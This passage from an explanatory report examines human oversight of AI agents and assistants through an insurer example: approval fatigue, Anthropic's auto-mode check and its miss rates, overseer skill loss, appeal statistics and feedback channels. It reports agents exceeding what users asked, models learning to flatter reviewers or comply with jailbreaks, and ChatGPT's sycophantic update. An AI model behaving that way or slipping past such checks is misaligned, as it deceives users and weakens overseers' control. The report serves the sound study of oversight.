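One weakness of the table is that it treats each action separately. The washing-machine error began with a lookup, the least risky action of all, but the harm came from a payment. So the employee who approves the payment needs to see which policy the agent opened and where each figure came from.

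Sorting actions by seriousness saves a lot of attention. If the agent handles 400 claims a month and takes about 50 actions on each, that makes about 20,000 actions. An employee who spent 15 seconds approving each one would need about 83 hours. In the same time, she could spend 15 minutes on each of 333 serious actions.

The share of actions that need this much care may be small. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed almost a million tool uses by agents that customers had built on the company's Claude models. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions. About half of the activity was software development, where people can usually restore an earlier version. The insurer's share would be higher because nearly every claim ends with a payment or a letter.

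### How developers oversee their agents

Most evidence about people who oversee agents comes from software developers, who adopted agents early. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used agents at work at least weekly. Most had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, because developers elsewhere were often reluctant to discuss confidential work.

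Much of their oversight happened before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed files it must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They also split large tasks into small ones they could test separately. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would make a technical decision in one place and forget it hours later in another.

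The developers rarely watched an agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small and quick. When developers noticed a problem during a run, their attempts to correct the agent often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Developers talked most about reviewing the finished code, which they found harder than reviewing their own. After each correction they felt they had to read everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts too. To cope with this, they used four shortcuts:

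- they treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done
- they took passing tests as proof that the code was correct
- they skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd
- they trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

In an example of the last shortcut, one developer released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and it all "looked legit".

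The same shortcuts would have failed in the washing machine case, because the plan was sound, the sum was correct for the policy the agent had opened, and nothing looked odd.

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since nobody can read everything an agent produces and still save time. Developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code in a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. But interviews cannot show how many errors each shortcut lets through. These interviews took place in July and August 2025 at well-funded companies and mostly covered small tasks, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours.

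*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports similar findings from more recent interviews. How closely the software practitioners watched agents depended on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. Several skipped the agent's reasoning because there was too much of it. One said that following it too closely turned them from someone who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

### What happens when people approve everything

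Anthropic has published its own unusually detailed figures on how people supervise Claude Code, a programming agent that it sells.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but not every interruption reflects careful oversight. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

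People who approve each step may stop paying close attention because the agent asks so often, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as a reason for replacing most approvals with an automatic check, and reports that users accepted 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Yet users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

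Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more requests. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

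The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding their approval to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have required all those interruptions.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, however, and people may be more careful with their employer's database. The experiment also did not test people who approve only three or four important actions a day. Willison (2026) is convinced that constant approval does not work. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the check, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

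Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the sessions.

An automatic check can also miss actions that are dangerous only because nobody asked for them. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the check missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Anthropic has made the check the default on most of its plans, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

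### Do overseers lose their skills?

People take much longer to rebuild lost skills than to recover from tiredness by taking a break. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires.

They start from the fact that the user of an agent is usually also its overseer. She has her own work to finish and must also judge a fast stream of actions, so she relies on quick impressions. She also gets less practice at the work itself, as in Bainbridge's ironies of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may train their systems on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to write smoother summaries instead of doing better work.

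The evidence they cite is strongest for the separate parts of this argument. It includes 1995 research on people who lose track of a situation once automation handles it, and an observational study of the risk that doctors become less skilled at colonoscopies after working with AI. They also cite a review of research on students who rely too much on chatbots, and early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. For agents, they rely on the interview study of 17 developers that Passi co-wrote, and on personal accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post.

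None of this research follows people who oversee agents for months and measures whether they catch fewer errors over time. The conclusion that they do is a reasonable inference from other kinds of work. Anthropic's experiment does not test this, because a decline within one session is a sign of fatigue, not lost skill. The training loop is even more speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

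Overseeing an agent is harder than judging search results, so people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. Practice may still help, since experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often, which may be a sign of learning.

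#### Friction, awareness and practice

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction at important moments. An agent could ask the user to record her own view before it shows its recommendation, offer several options instead of one to accept or reject, or ask what evidence would change her mind. Developers should also build displays that help her catch up on what the agent is doing. For instance, the agent could finish a group of related actions, then show her all the changes together.

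The insurer's software could have the employee work out the payment from the invoice and the policy before it shows the agent's figure. She would open the policy for the house, arrive at €1,650 and see that the agent's figure was different. But in the heart-sound experiment, doctors who made their own judgement first did no better, so the insurer should test this on its own staff.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations using agents train people to evaluate an agent's work critically and to notice when their own attention is fading. They also recommend breaks and rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI so that people keep their knowledge of the subject. The person who approves an action should not benefit from its approval. If the insurer pays employees by the number of claims they close, it encourages them to click "approve".

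They also suggest watching for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data to rate staff. Their list draws on earlier research, but they did not test whether the measures work together. They also acknowledge early evidence that people like systems less when the systems discourage overreliance.

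### Fewer approvals, better placed

Others argue that agents should ask for approval less often because human attention is limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports signs that approval of every action is "already showing strain". It describes a move towards graduated autonomy, in which operators choose among several forms of oversight according to the task's length and stakes. For example, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

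*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the case with two imagined guards, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second guard's reviewer is so used to clicking "approve" that they let a dangerous one through. The paper's results come from modelling, not from a study of reviewers, but Anthropic's experiment suggests the same thing.

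This position overlaps with that of Mitchell and colleagues, who also treat expert attention as scarce and whose proposals include automatic checks and limits on what an agent may do alone. Friction works only when there are few approvals, because nobody will work out 20,000 answers before seeing the agent's. The two positions differ on how much can be solved by placing approvals better. If software handles every routine claim, employees see only the difficult ones and get no practice on the easy ones that taught them the job. After two years, the insurer might have nobody who can tell when the figure on a well-designed approval screen is wrong.

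Automatic monitoring also needs supervision. As with the assistant's answers, the insurer should check a random sample of the actions the monitor let through and plant errors among the payments awaiting approval.

To keep its employees in practice, the insurer could have them settle every tenth claim, or forty a month, without the agent. The agent could work on the same claims but would not have permission to change records, send letters or pay anyone. Where the two results differed, a senior colleague would find out which was right. The insurer would save less time than it had hoped, but employees would still know how to settle a claim, and the comparison would show how often the agent opens the wrong policy.

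## What does tracking outcomes reveal that checking outputs does not?

Some harm appears only when somebody compares many cases or finds out what customers did afterwards. The insurer's reviewers can miss it even if they read every answer and payment carefully, because each looks reasonable on its own.

### Harm that no single output shows

Suppose the policy allows the claims agent to ask a customer for a second repair estimate before it pays. A reviewer who looks at one such request will find nothing wrong. But 100 of the month's 400 claims come from customers who write with many language mistakes, and the agent asks 30 of them for a second estimate. It asks only 36 of the other 300, or 12%. If a third of the people it asks find this too much trouble and drop their claim, 10% of the customers who make many language mistakes go unpaid, compared with 4% of the others.

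The gap may have a good reason. Perhaps the first group sends in incomplete estimates more often, so the insurer should compare similar claims, such as water damage under €1,000 with a complete estimate attached. Small numbers can also mislead. If the insurer refuses four of 20 claims from one group, the underlying refusal rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, and the insurer would have to combine several months of claims to know more. It may not know who belongs to which group, and collecting that information creates a new privacy risk.

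A slow decline is also hard to see. Badagi and colleagues, who work at the consultancy Thoughtworks, warn that a model provider can quietly update its model, so a system that passes its tests today can fail them later even though nobody at the organisation changed anything. They recommend tracking test scores over weeks instead of relying on a single pass, but give no data on how often such declines happen.

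The insurer would need a long time to detect a rise in serious errors from its random sample. The 450 unflagged answers that reviewers read each month contain about three serious errors. If an update made such errors 50% more common, the sample would contain four or five, which could easily be chance. The rise would start to stand out only after six months, when the total would be about 27 instead of 18. If the update made the answers vaguer but not wrong, reviewers might never object to any of them.

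Repeat contacts can show a decline sooner because the insurer can count them for all 10,000 conversations. If 800 customers contact it again within a week in a normal month, and 900 do in the month after the update, chance is unlikely to explain the rise. A storm still could, so the insurer should run its fixed test questions again before it concludes that the model caused the rise.

Customers who give up leave much less evidence. The daughter asked one question about the burst pipe, got an answer and never came back, just as a customer would if the assistant had solved her problem. To find people like her father, the insurer could phone a random sample of customers who asked whether something was covered and then filed no claim. An employee who asked the daughter what had happened with the flat would probably hear about the plumber's bill.

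### Work that moves to other staff

An AI system can also shift work from one place to another. Suppose the insurer's staff used to take 5,000 calls a month at six minutes each, which is 500 hours. The assistant now answers the easy questions, so staff take only 4,000 calls. But these calls average eight minutes, because the hard questions remain and some callers have been given a wrong answer that staff must first correct. The total is now 533 hours. A manager who counts calls will report a 20% fall even though the staff's workload has risen.

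In 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's biggest bank, planned to cut 45 call-centre jobs because of an AI voice bot, but reversed the decision after pushback and evidence that call volumes had not fallen as expected, according to International Business Times Australia's *Commonwealth Bank Axes 119 More Jobs in Fresh Round of Cuts* (2026). The bank said it had announced the cuts in "error", according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*, attributes the reversal to pressure from the finance workers' union.

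The bank misread call volume and planned its staffing around a fall in calls that did not come. Counting the calls a bot answers would not have shown whether the bank needed fewer staff, since some of those callers may ring again and ask for a person. It is safer to decide about jobs only after the hours employees spend on calls have fallen for several months, with waiting times no longer than before.

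The bank has since expanded its use of AI. By May 2026 its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, Information Age reports, and an outsourcing company had reportedly cut hundreds of jobs in the bank's chat service. A resolution rate needs a careful definition of "resolved". If the bank counts a customer who closes the chat window in frustration as resolved, a worse chatbot could get a better score. An organisation can guard against this by also counting how many "resolved" customers come back within a week through any channel, including the telephone.

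### What each measure stands for

No single figure covers all these problems, so the insurer needs several.

| Measure | What it stands for | When it arrives | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals and reversals | Wrong refusals that a customer contested | Weeks to months later | Make it harder to appeal |
| Complaints | Harm that a customer noticed and reported | Days to months later | Record complaints as "questions" |
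| Repeat contacts | Answers that did not solve the problem | Within days | Count only customers who return to the same channel |
| Corrections | Errors that staff found and fixed | Days to months later | Fix errors without recording them |
| Results by group | Unequal treatment | Often months later, because small groups need time | Use groups so broad that the differences average out |
| Staff workload | Work that the system leaves to people | Within weeks | Count cases instead of hours |

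Appeal results arrive late, so an error can harm more people before the insurer finds it. If a customer gets a wrong refusal in March, appeals in May and wins in July, the insurer has given other people the same wrong refusal for four months. Repeat contacts arrive much earlier but are harder to interpret, because people also get in touch again to say thank you or to ask about something else. The insurer can use repeat contacts to decide where to look for errors and appeal results to find out how much harm it did.

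People can game a measure without bad intentions. A team leader with a target for fewer complaints may sincerely think that a customer who "only wanted to know why" was asking a question rather than complaining. Reading the measures in pairs therefore helps. If complaints fall while repeat contacts rise, the complaint form has probably become harder to find, or staff have changed what they record as a complaint.

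### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People misread appeals more often than any other measure. Suppose the insurer refuses 1,000 claims with the help of AI. Customers appeal against 20 of the refusals, and the insurer overturns 12. The reversal rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

The 60% reversal rate leaves the overall error rate unknown, because nobody has looked at the other 980 refusals. The share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 1.2% (12 in 1,000), if all 980 were correct, to 99.2%, if all were mistakes. People who appeal differ from people who do not, since they may have stronger cases, more money at stake or a relative who can help with the forms.

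The insurer can find out more by auditing refusals that nobody appealed. It picks 100 of the 980 at random and has experienced claims staff decide each one again from the file, without telling them that the reason for the audit is to look for mistakes in one direction. Say they find ten wrong refusals:

wrong refusals ≈ 12 + (10 ÷ 100 × 980) = 12 + 98 = 110

The estimated 110 mistakes are 11% of the 1,000. Appeals corrected only 12 of them, so about nine in ten of the customers the insurer wrongly refused got nothing.

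An audit of 100 files leaves a lot of uncertainty. With ten errors in the sample, the true error rate among unappealed refusals could be from about 5% to 18%, which puts the total between roughly 60 and 185 wrong refusals, or 6% to 18.5%. If each file takes 25 minutes, the audit takes about 42 hours. Auditing four times as many files would take 167 hours and narrow the range to roughly 85 to 140. The smaller audit is enough to show a serious problem, and the insurer could use the other 125 hours to fix it.

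The estimate also assumes that the auditors and the people who decide appeals are always right. If the auditors recognised only 80% of the wrong refusals they read, the estimate would rise to about 135. But a reversal does not always mean that the first decision was a mistake. A customer may add a missing invoice to her appeal, in which case the insurer was right to refuse the claim on the papers it had and right to pay it later.

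### Appeals in American health insurance

Medicare Advantage provides a real example on a much larger scale. These private plans cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and often require a patient to get approval before a treatment. In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which examined requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after a hospital stay. In June 2024 the 19 insurers it covers refused 12% of these requests. Patients and their doctors appealed against 18% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed refusals.

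For every 1,000 refusals, that means 180 appeals and 171 reversals, with 820 refusals that nobody contested. HHS OIG concludes that some patients did not get necessary care at first and that the uncontested refusals are a concern, but the figures don't show how many of those 820 were wrong.

Insurers may also reverse refusals to avoid an outside review. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), if an insurer upholds its refusal, the appeal goes to an independent reviewer, and the plan's public star rating suffers if that reviewer disagrees. An insurer that expects few appeals might find it cheaper to reverse nearly all of them. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed refusals for skilled nursing, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A rate that high could come from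 very bad first decisions, a policy of not fighting appeals, or both.

Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. The American Hospital Association reports that reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation, another kind of care, ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers. The insurer with 14% may make better first decisions, or it may just be less willing to reverse them.

An audit avoids this problem because it does not depend on who appeals. HHS OIG carried one out for an earlier report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, it drew a random sample of 250 requests refused by 15 of the largest insurers during one week in June 2019, and had doctors examine the medical records. It found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure is not directly comparable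 with the 95%, because the audit covered many kinds of treatment and its sample is now seven years old. But the audit measured how often a refusal is wrong, which is what people usually want to know.

A successful appeal does not undo all the harm. KFF reports that the first refusal delayed care by five to six days on average, and patients may have to pay for the extra days in hospital.

In the 2026 figures, insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests for nursing home residents, compared with 11% for everyone else. Part of this difference could have a medical explanation, since nursing homes already provide some care. HHS OIG does not claim to know the reason and recommends that the government find out. A reviewer who saw only one resident's refusal could not have detected the difference.

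### What is known about nH Predict

These figures do not show what part AI played, because the 2026 findings do not break down refusals by the tool used. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth over one such tool, nH Predict, made by its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers. The families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to cut off care that the patients' plans should have paid for.

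The often-repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate comes from the families' complaint, which bases it on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, about two in every 1,000 patients appealed, and the 90% applies only to their cases. The error rate among the other 998 could be higher or much lower.

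HHS OIG found that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth refused 14% of the requests it processed, compared with 11% for insurers that decided for themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's refusals on appeal. These findings cover patients who wanted to enter a facility, while the lawsuit is about patients whose cover ended after they were already in care, so they do not confirm the families' figure.

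In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the accompanying duty of good faith. Both depend on UnitedHealth's written statement that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so a court could rule on them without establishing how often nH Predict was wrong.

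The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the nH Predict tool works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how an internal AI Review Board supervised it, but not the source code or data. UnitedHealth disputes that the tool makes coverage decisions, and the court left that question for later. The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That finding is from Senate staff, not the court, and other changes in the same years could have contributed to the rise.

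In May, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action on behalf of other patients. Under that order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed, since more scheduling orders followed, the latest on 18 September. Georgetown Law's case tracker lists no ruling on a class action or on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. The 90% figure and the claim that the tool replaced doctors are still allegations.

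HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If this is accurate, frequent agreement between staff and the tool would not be evidence that the tool was right, because staff had a strong reason to agree with it. The court has ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about this care.

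### From signal to remedy

After its findings on nursing care, HHS OIG recommended that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, address the causes of such unreliable first decisions. CMS did not explicitly agree or disagree. It is testing more detailed data collection this year and expects to require it from 2027, but KFF thinks the data will take several years to become available.

The insurer can respond faster if it sets thresholds before anything goes wrong. A threshold is a result that starts an investigation whether or not anyone is worried. For frequent events, it should lie outside the normal range. If repeat contacts usually vary between 750 and 850 a month, 900 would be sensible. For serious harm, one confirmed case should be enough. A lower threshold catches problems earlier but gives staff more false alarms to investigate. Each threshold needs a named owner, such as the head of claims,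 with authority to suspend part of the service, and a deputy to cover holidays.

Suppose an employee telephones the daughter as part of the random sample six months after the policy terms changed, and learns about the burst pipe. One wrong refusal that cost a customer a plumber's bill exceeds the threshold, so the head of claims opens an investigation. The log contains the question, the system prompt, the booklet and the answer, and within an hour somebody sees that the booklet is out of date.

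The head of claims can keep the assistant running for other questions. About forty customers a month ask about empty homes, few enough for staff to answer until the problem is fixed. The team has to replace the booklet and check every other limit that changed with it, because rolling back the system prompt would not help.

Stopping the error does not help the customers who already have a wrong answer, about sixty of them at ten a month. The insurer can find their conversations by searching the log for questions about empty homes, but if it keeps only redacted copies, these do not contain the customers' names. It therefore needs a separate, well-protected list that links each conversation to a customer, which only a few people may open and only for a purpose like this one. That list is personal data, so the insurer has to delete it when it deletes the redacted copies.

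In its letter to these customers, the insurer should say plainly that the answer was wrong, explain the correct limit and invite them to claim, even if the usual deadline has passed. It should also ask whose home it was, because the person who lost money may not be the person who typed the question. Some people will ignore the letter, so the insurer should phone those who do not reply. The father should get back what he paid for the repairs, minus his normal share.

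Finally, the team adds new test questions about a home that has been empty for forty days and homes empty for just under and just over the sixty-day limit. The assistant must pass them before it may answer such questions again. The insurer can then check whether the repair also works for customers. If they now get the right answer, claims for homes that were empty for thirty to sixty days should rise over the next few months.

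## How are user feedback channels built, and what do they miss?

In the example, the insurer learned about the burst pipe only because an employee happened to telephone the daughter. Customers and staff who notice a mistake can report it much sooner, and they often know things that are not in the log, such as what the plumber charged. But they have to notice the mistake, have an easy way to report it and have a reason to bother.

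### Six channels

| Channel | Who uses it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The few customers who bother to rate | Whether the answer seemed good at the time |
| Report button with reasons | Customers who think something is wrong | What kind of problem it is, in a form the insurer can count |
| Free text | Customers who have time and write easily | Details that nobody thought of putting on the list |
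| Request for a human | Customers who are stuck, worried or in a hurry | Which questions the assistant handles badly |
| Staff corrections | Call-centre and claims employees | What the right answer would have been |
| Behaviour, such as rephrasing or leaving | Everyone, without meaning to | Where conversations may be going wrong |

The list of reasons should be short but include an option such as "I lost money because of this answer". Otherwise the insurer will hear about bad answers but not their consequences. Requests for a human are informative only if people can get one. If callers wait forty minutes, fewer will ask, and a manager may conclude that the assistant has improved.

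Staff corrections are probably the most useful reports because they include the right answer. An employee who looks up the current limit and gives a caller the correct figure has already done most of what an investigator would do. But if recording the correction takes more than a click or two, she will take the next call without recording it, and the assistant will repeat the error.

Behaviour is the hardest kind of feedback to interpret. Customers may rephrase a question because the answer was bad or because they thought of a better question, and they may leave because they gave up or because they were satisfied. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a study of real conversations with chatbots, reports that only 1.25% of users' messages contained positive feedback, since satisfied users often end the conversation without comment.

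### People outside the chat window

The father has never seen the button, so the insurer could give people like him another way to report problems. It could print a telephone number and a postal address on its letters and policy documents, and accept reports without an account or a conversation number. He may not know that an AI was involved, so employees who take ordinary complaints should ask where the information came from. A relative or adviser should be able to report on his behalf. The investigator must also protect the daughter's privacy, and can correct the decision about his policy without showing him what she wrote.

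Employees need a way to object to how the company uses the assistant, as well as a button for correcting its answers. An employee may think the assistant should not answer questions about cover at all, or that her targets leave her no time to check its answers. Her manager may have chosen the assistant or have a bonus that depends on it, so she should be able to write to somebody outside her department, such as internal audit. That person should keep her name confidential, have to reply by a fixed date and be able to take the matter to the board. The insurer should also promise in writing that an honest report will not affect her pay or position.

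Without such protection, staff may keep quiet even about obvious errors. Staff at naviHealth reportedly risked discipline for missing targets based on a tool's predictions, and few people in that position would volunteer that the tool was wrong. Anonymous reports help a little, but in a team of five the details may reveal who wrote them. An investigator also can't ask an anonymous colleague questions unless the software lets them exchange messages.

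### One report from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks whether her policy covers an electric bike kept in a cellar she shares with her neighbours. The assistant answers yes. A week later she reads the policy and finds that it covers bikes in shared rooms only if the owner locks them to something fixed. She presses the report button, chooses "The answer is wrong" and types in what she found.

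The software attaches her question, the answer, the version of the system prompt and the documents it fetched. Because an employee will read the whole conversation, the insurer asks for her consent on the form. It asks separately whether it may use the conversation to train a model. She can refuse both and still send the report, though the investigator will then have only her description.

The software then removes her name, address and policy number, and stores her email address separately so somebody can reply. It must keep the fact that she shares the cellar, because the error depends on it.

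Next, an employee sorts the report by how much harm the error could do, how many people it could affect and whether it is still happening. Tone should count for little. This polite report should come before a furious complaint about a slow answer, because a stolen electric bike may cost €3,000 and other customers may be getting the same answer today. The insurer might allow one working day for a report like this and two weeks for a complaint about wording.

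The report goes to a named investigator, Maria, because with a shared inbox everyone may assume that a colleague is dealing with it. She has a deputy for when she is away. Since the assistant's answers vary, Maria asks it the same question ten times, and gets the wrong answer seven times. The policy booklet is correct, but the software also fetched a page from the insurer's website where the insurer promises cover for "bikes in your cellar", a phrase written with private cellars in mind.

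Maria writes to the customer the same day to confirm that the customer was right and explain the rule about locks. She has the page rewritten and looks for other customers who got the same answer. Then she adds two permanent test questions, one about a shared cellar and one about a private cellar, because a clumsy correction could make the assistant refuse cover for both. Once the assistant passes, she writes to the customer again to say what has changed, since customers who never hear back have little reason to report the next error.

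Maria's record of the case can be useful long afterwards. In Jerry and colleagues' design for medication instructions, each piece of feedback identifies the exact part of the screen it concerns. Reviewers also rate from 1 to 5 how easy the text is to understand, and can add comments. With a similar log, the insurer might find after a year that six separate reports traced back to web pages without an owner, and fix that shared cause.

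### How many errors do users report?

Suppose all 10,000 of the month's answers go out without review. Customers notice 100 of the 200 serious errors and report 5% of those they notice. They also complain about 1% of the 9,800 sound answers, perhaps because they dislike what the policy says.

reports of serious errors = 100 × 5% = 5

complaints about sound answers = 9,800 × 1% = 98

The insurer receives 103 reports, and only five of them concern a serious error. The other 195 serious errors go unreported.

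After a few weeks of this, an investigator may well start to treat reports as noise. But 103 answers picked at random would contain only about two serious errors, so serious errors are still more than twice as common among the reports. Some of the 98 complaints will also be useful in other ways, for example if an answer was correct but nobody could understand it.

The total number of reports is almost useless as a measure of quality. If the number of serious errors doubled to 400, the insurer would get ten true reports and 96 complaints about sound answers. The total would rise from 103 to 106, a change too small to notice. The insurer should therefore count confirmed errors, although a count as small as five varies a good deal from month to month.

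Making errors easier to report would help, but only with the errors customers notice. If they reported 20% of those, the insurer would hear about 20 of the 200. Even if they reported all the errors they noticed, it would hear about only 100. To hear about more, it has to help customers notice errors, for instance by showing the relevant paragraph of the current policy beside the answer.

Some errors are much harder to notice than others. The old booklet leads to ten wrong answers a month about empty homes, all of which look reasonable. If one customer in ten noticed the mistake and 5% of those reported it, each wrong answer would have a 0.5% chance of being reported. After six months and sixty wrong answers, the insurer would have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.995^60) of having received even one report.

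### What real users report

The 5% is an assumption. No study described here measures what fraction of noticed errors people report, but several measure how often people give feedback at all.

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed nine weeks of conversations between 372 software developers at Google and a programming assistant in *Reading Between the Lines*. The developers could rate each answer with a thumbs up or down. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges (0.6%), and 2% of conversations contained at least one rating.

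The researchers then used a language model to classify the tone of the developers' follow-up messages. It labelled about 8% of exchanges as positive or negative, over 13 times as many as the developers had rated, and seven in eight of these were negative. Its labels matched those of human readers in 75% of the messages they checked. Such a tool could help the insurer find conversations worth reading, but Nam and colleagues point out that tone reflects how a user sees an answer. A user may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

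People give far more feedback when somebody asks for it as part of a task. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which 11 participants were to submit feedback after each analysis they completed with an AI agent. They sent 96 submissions for 111 conversations, and even the participant with the lowest response rate sent six for nine conversations. These were a few study volunteers, so customers would not be as thorough. But the insurer could reasonably ask its own staff to assess, say, every twentieth answer they use.

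How much feedback researchers find depends heavily on how they define it. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which fewer than 4% contained feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read just over a hundred conversations closely and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. The feedback included rephrased questions and requests for missing information, but rarely praise. When the researchers gave whole conversations to GPT-4o mini, a small language model, it detected only about 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback.

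When people do comment, their comments are often vague. Sharma and colleagues quote "wrong" and "The flow is not natural". They interviewed 16 people to find out why. Most would rephrase the question, start again, try another chatbot or do the work themselves. Some knew an answer was bad but could not explain what was wrong with it. The five participants with little experience using chatbots for complex tasks tended to give up, and several had not known they could give feedback.

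The researchers then built a chatbot with six features meant to make feedback easier, and 20 people tried it alongside ordinary ChatGPT. They gave more feedback, and of higher quality, with the new chatbot. The study covered corrections that help the user get a better answer during a conversation, not reports to the company, but it suggests that vague feedback is partly a design problem. The insurer could let customers mark the sentence they doubt instead of asking them to describe it.

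### Correcting a page and training a model

Maria's correction changed one web page. She knew which words had changed, could test the effect within minutes and could restore the old page. A change to the system prompt affects more answers, but the insurer can test it and roll it back in much the same way.

Developers can also use feedback to train the model itself. They collect many rated answers and adjust the model's internal numbers to make answers like the popular ones more likely. This can teach a model things that are hard to write as instructions, such as what makes an explanation clear. But nobody can trace what one customer's report changed, and the training may affect answers on subjects that no customer complained about. To undo it, the developer has to return to an earlier version of the model. Training is also a poor way to correct facts that change, because a model that had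 learned the rule about bike locks might keep repeating it after the insurer had dropped it.

Using feedback to train a model can also make the model worse. Liu and colleagues found this when training a model towards answers that users praised and away from those they criticised. In one of their two collections of conversations, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to make the model break its safety rules and praised it when it complied.

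Liu and colleagues then tried to use the content of users' criticism, not just the fact that users had criticised an answer. They gave a stronger model the original question, the bad answer and the user's criticism, and had it write a new answer. Training on these new answers improved results on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions. In part of the experiment, an automated judge compared the new answers with ones the same strong model had written from the question alone. The answers based on feedback won 48% of the comparisons when the judge could see the criticism and 19% when it could not. For many of these questions, using a stronger model apparently helped more than using the feedback.

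### How an update made ChatGPT flatter people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

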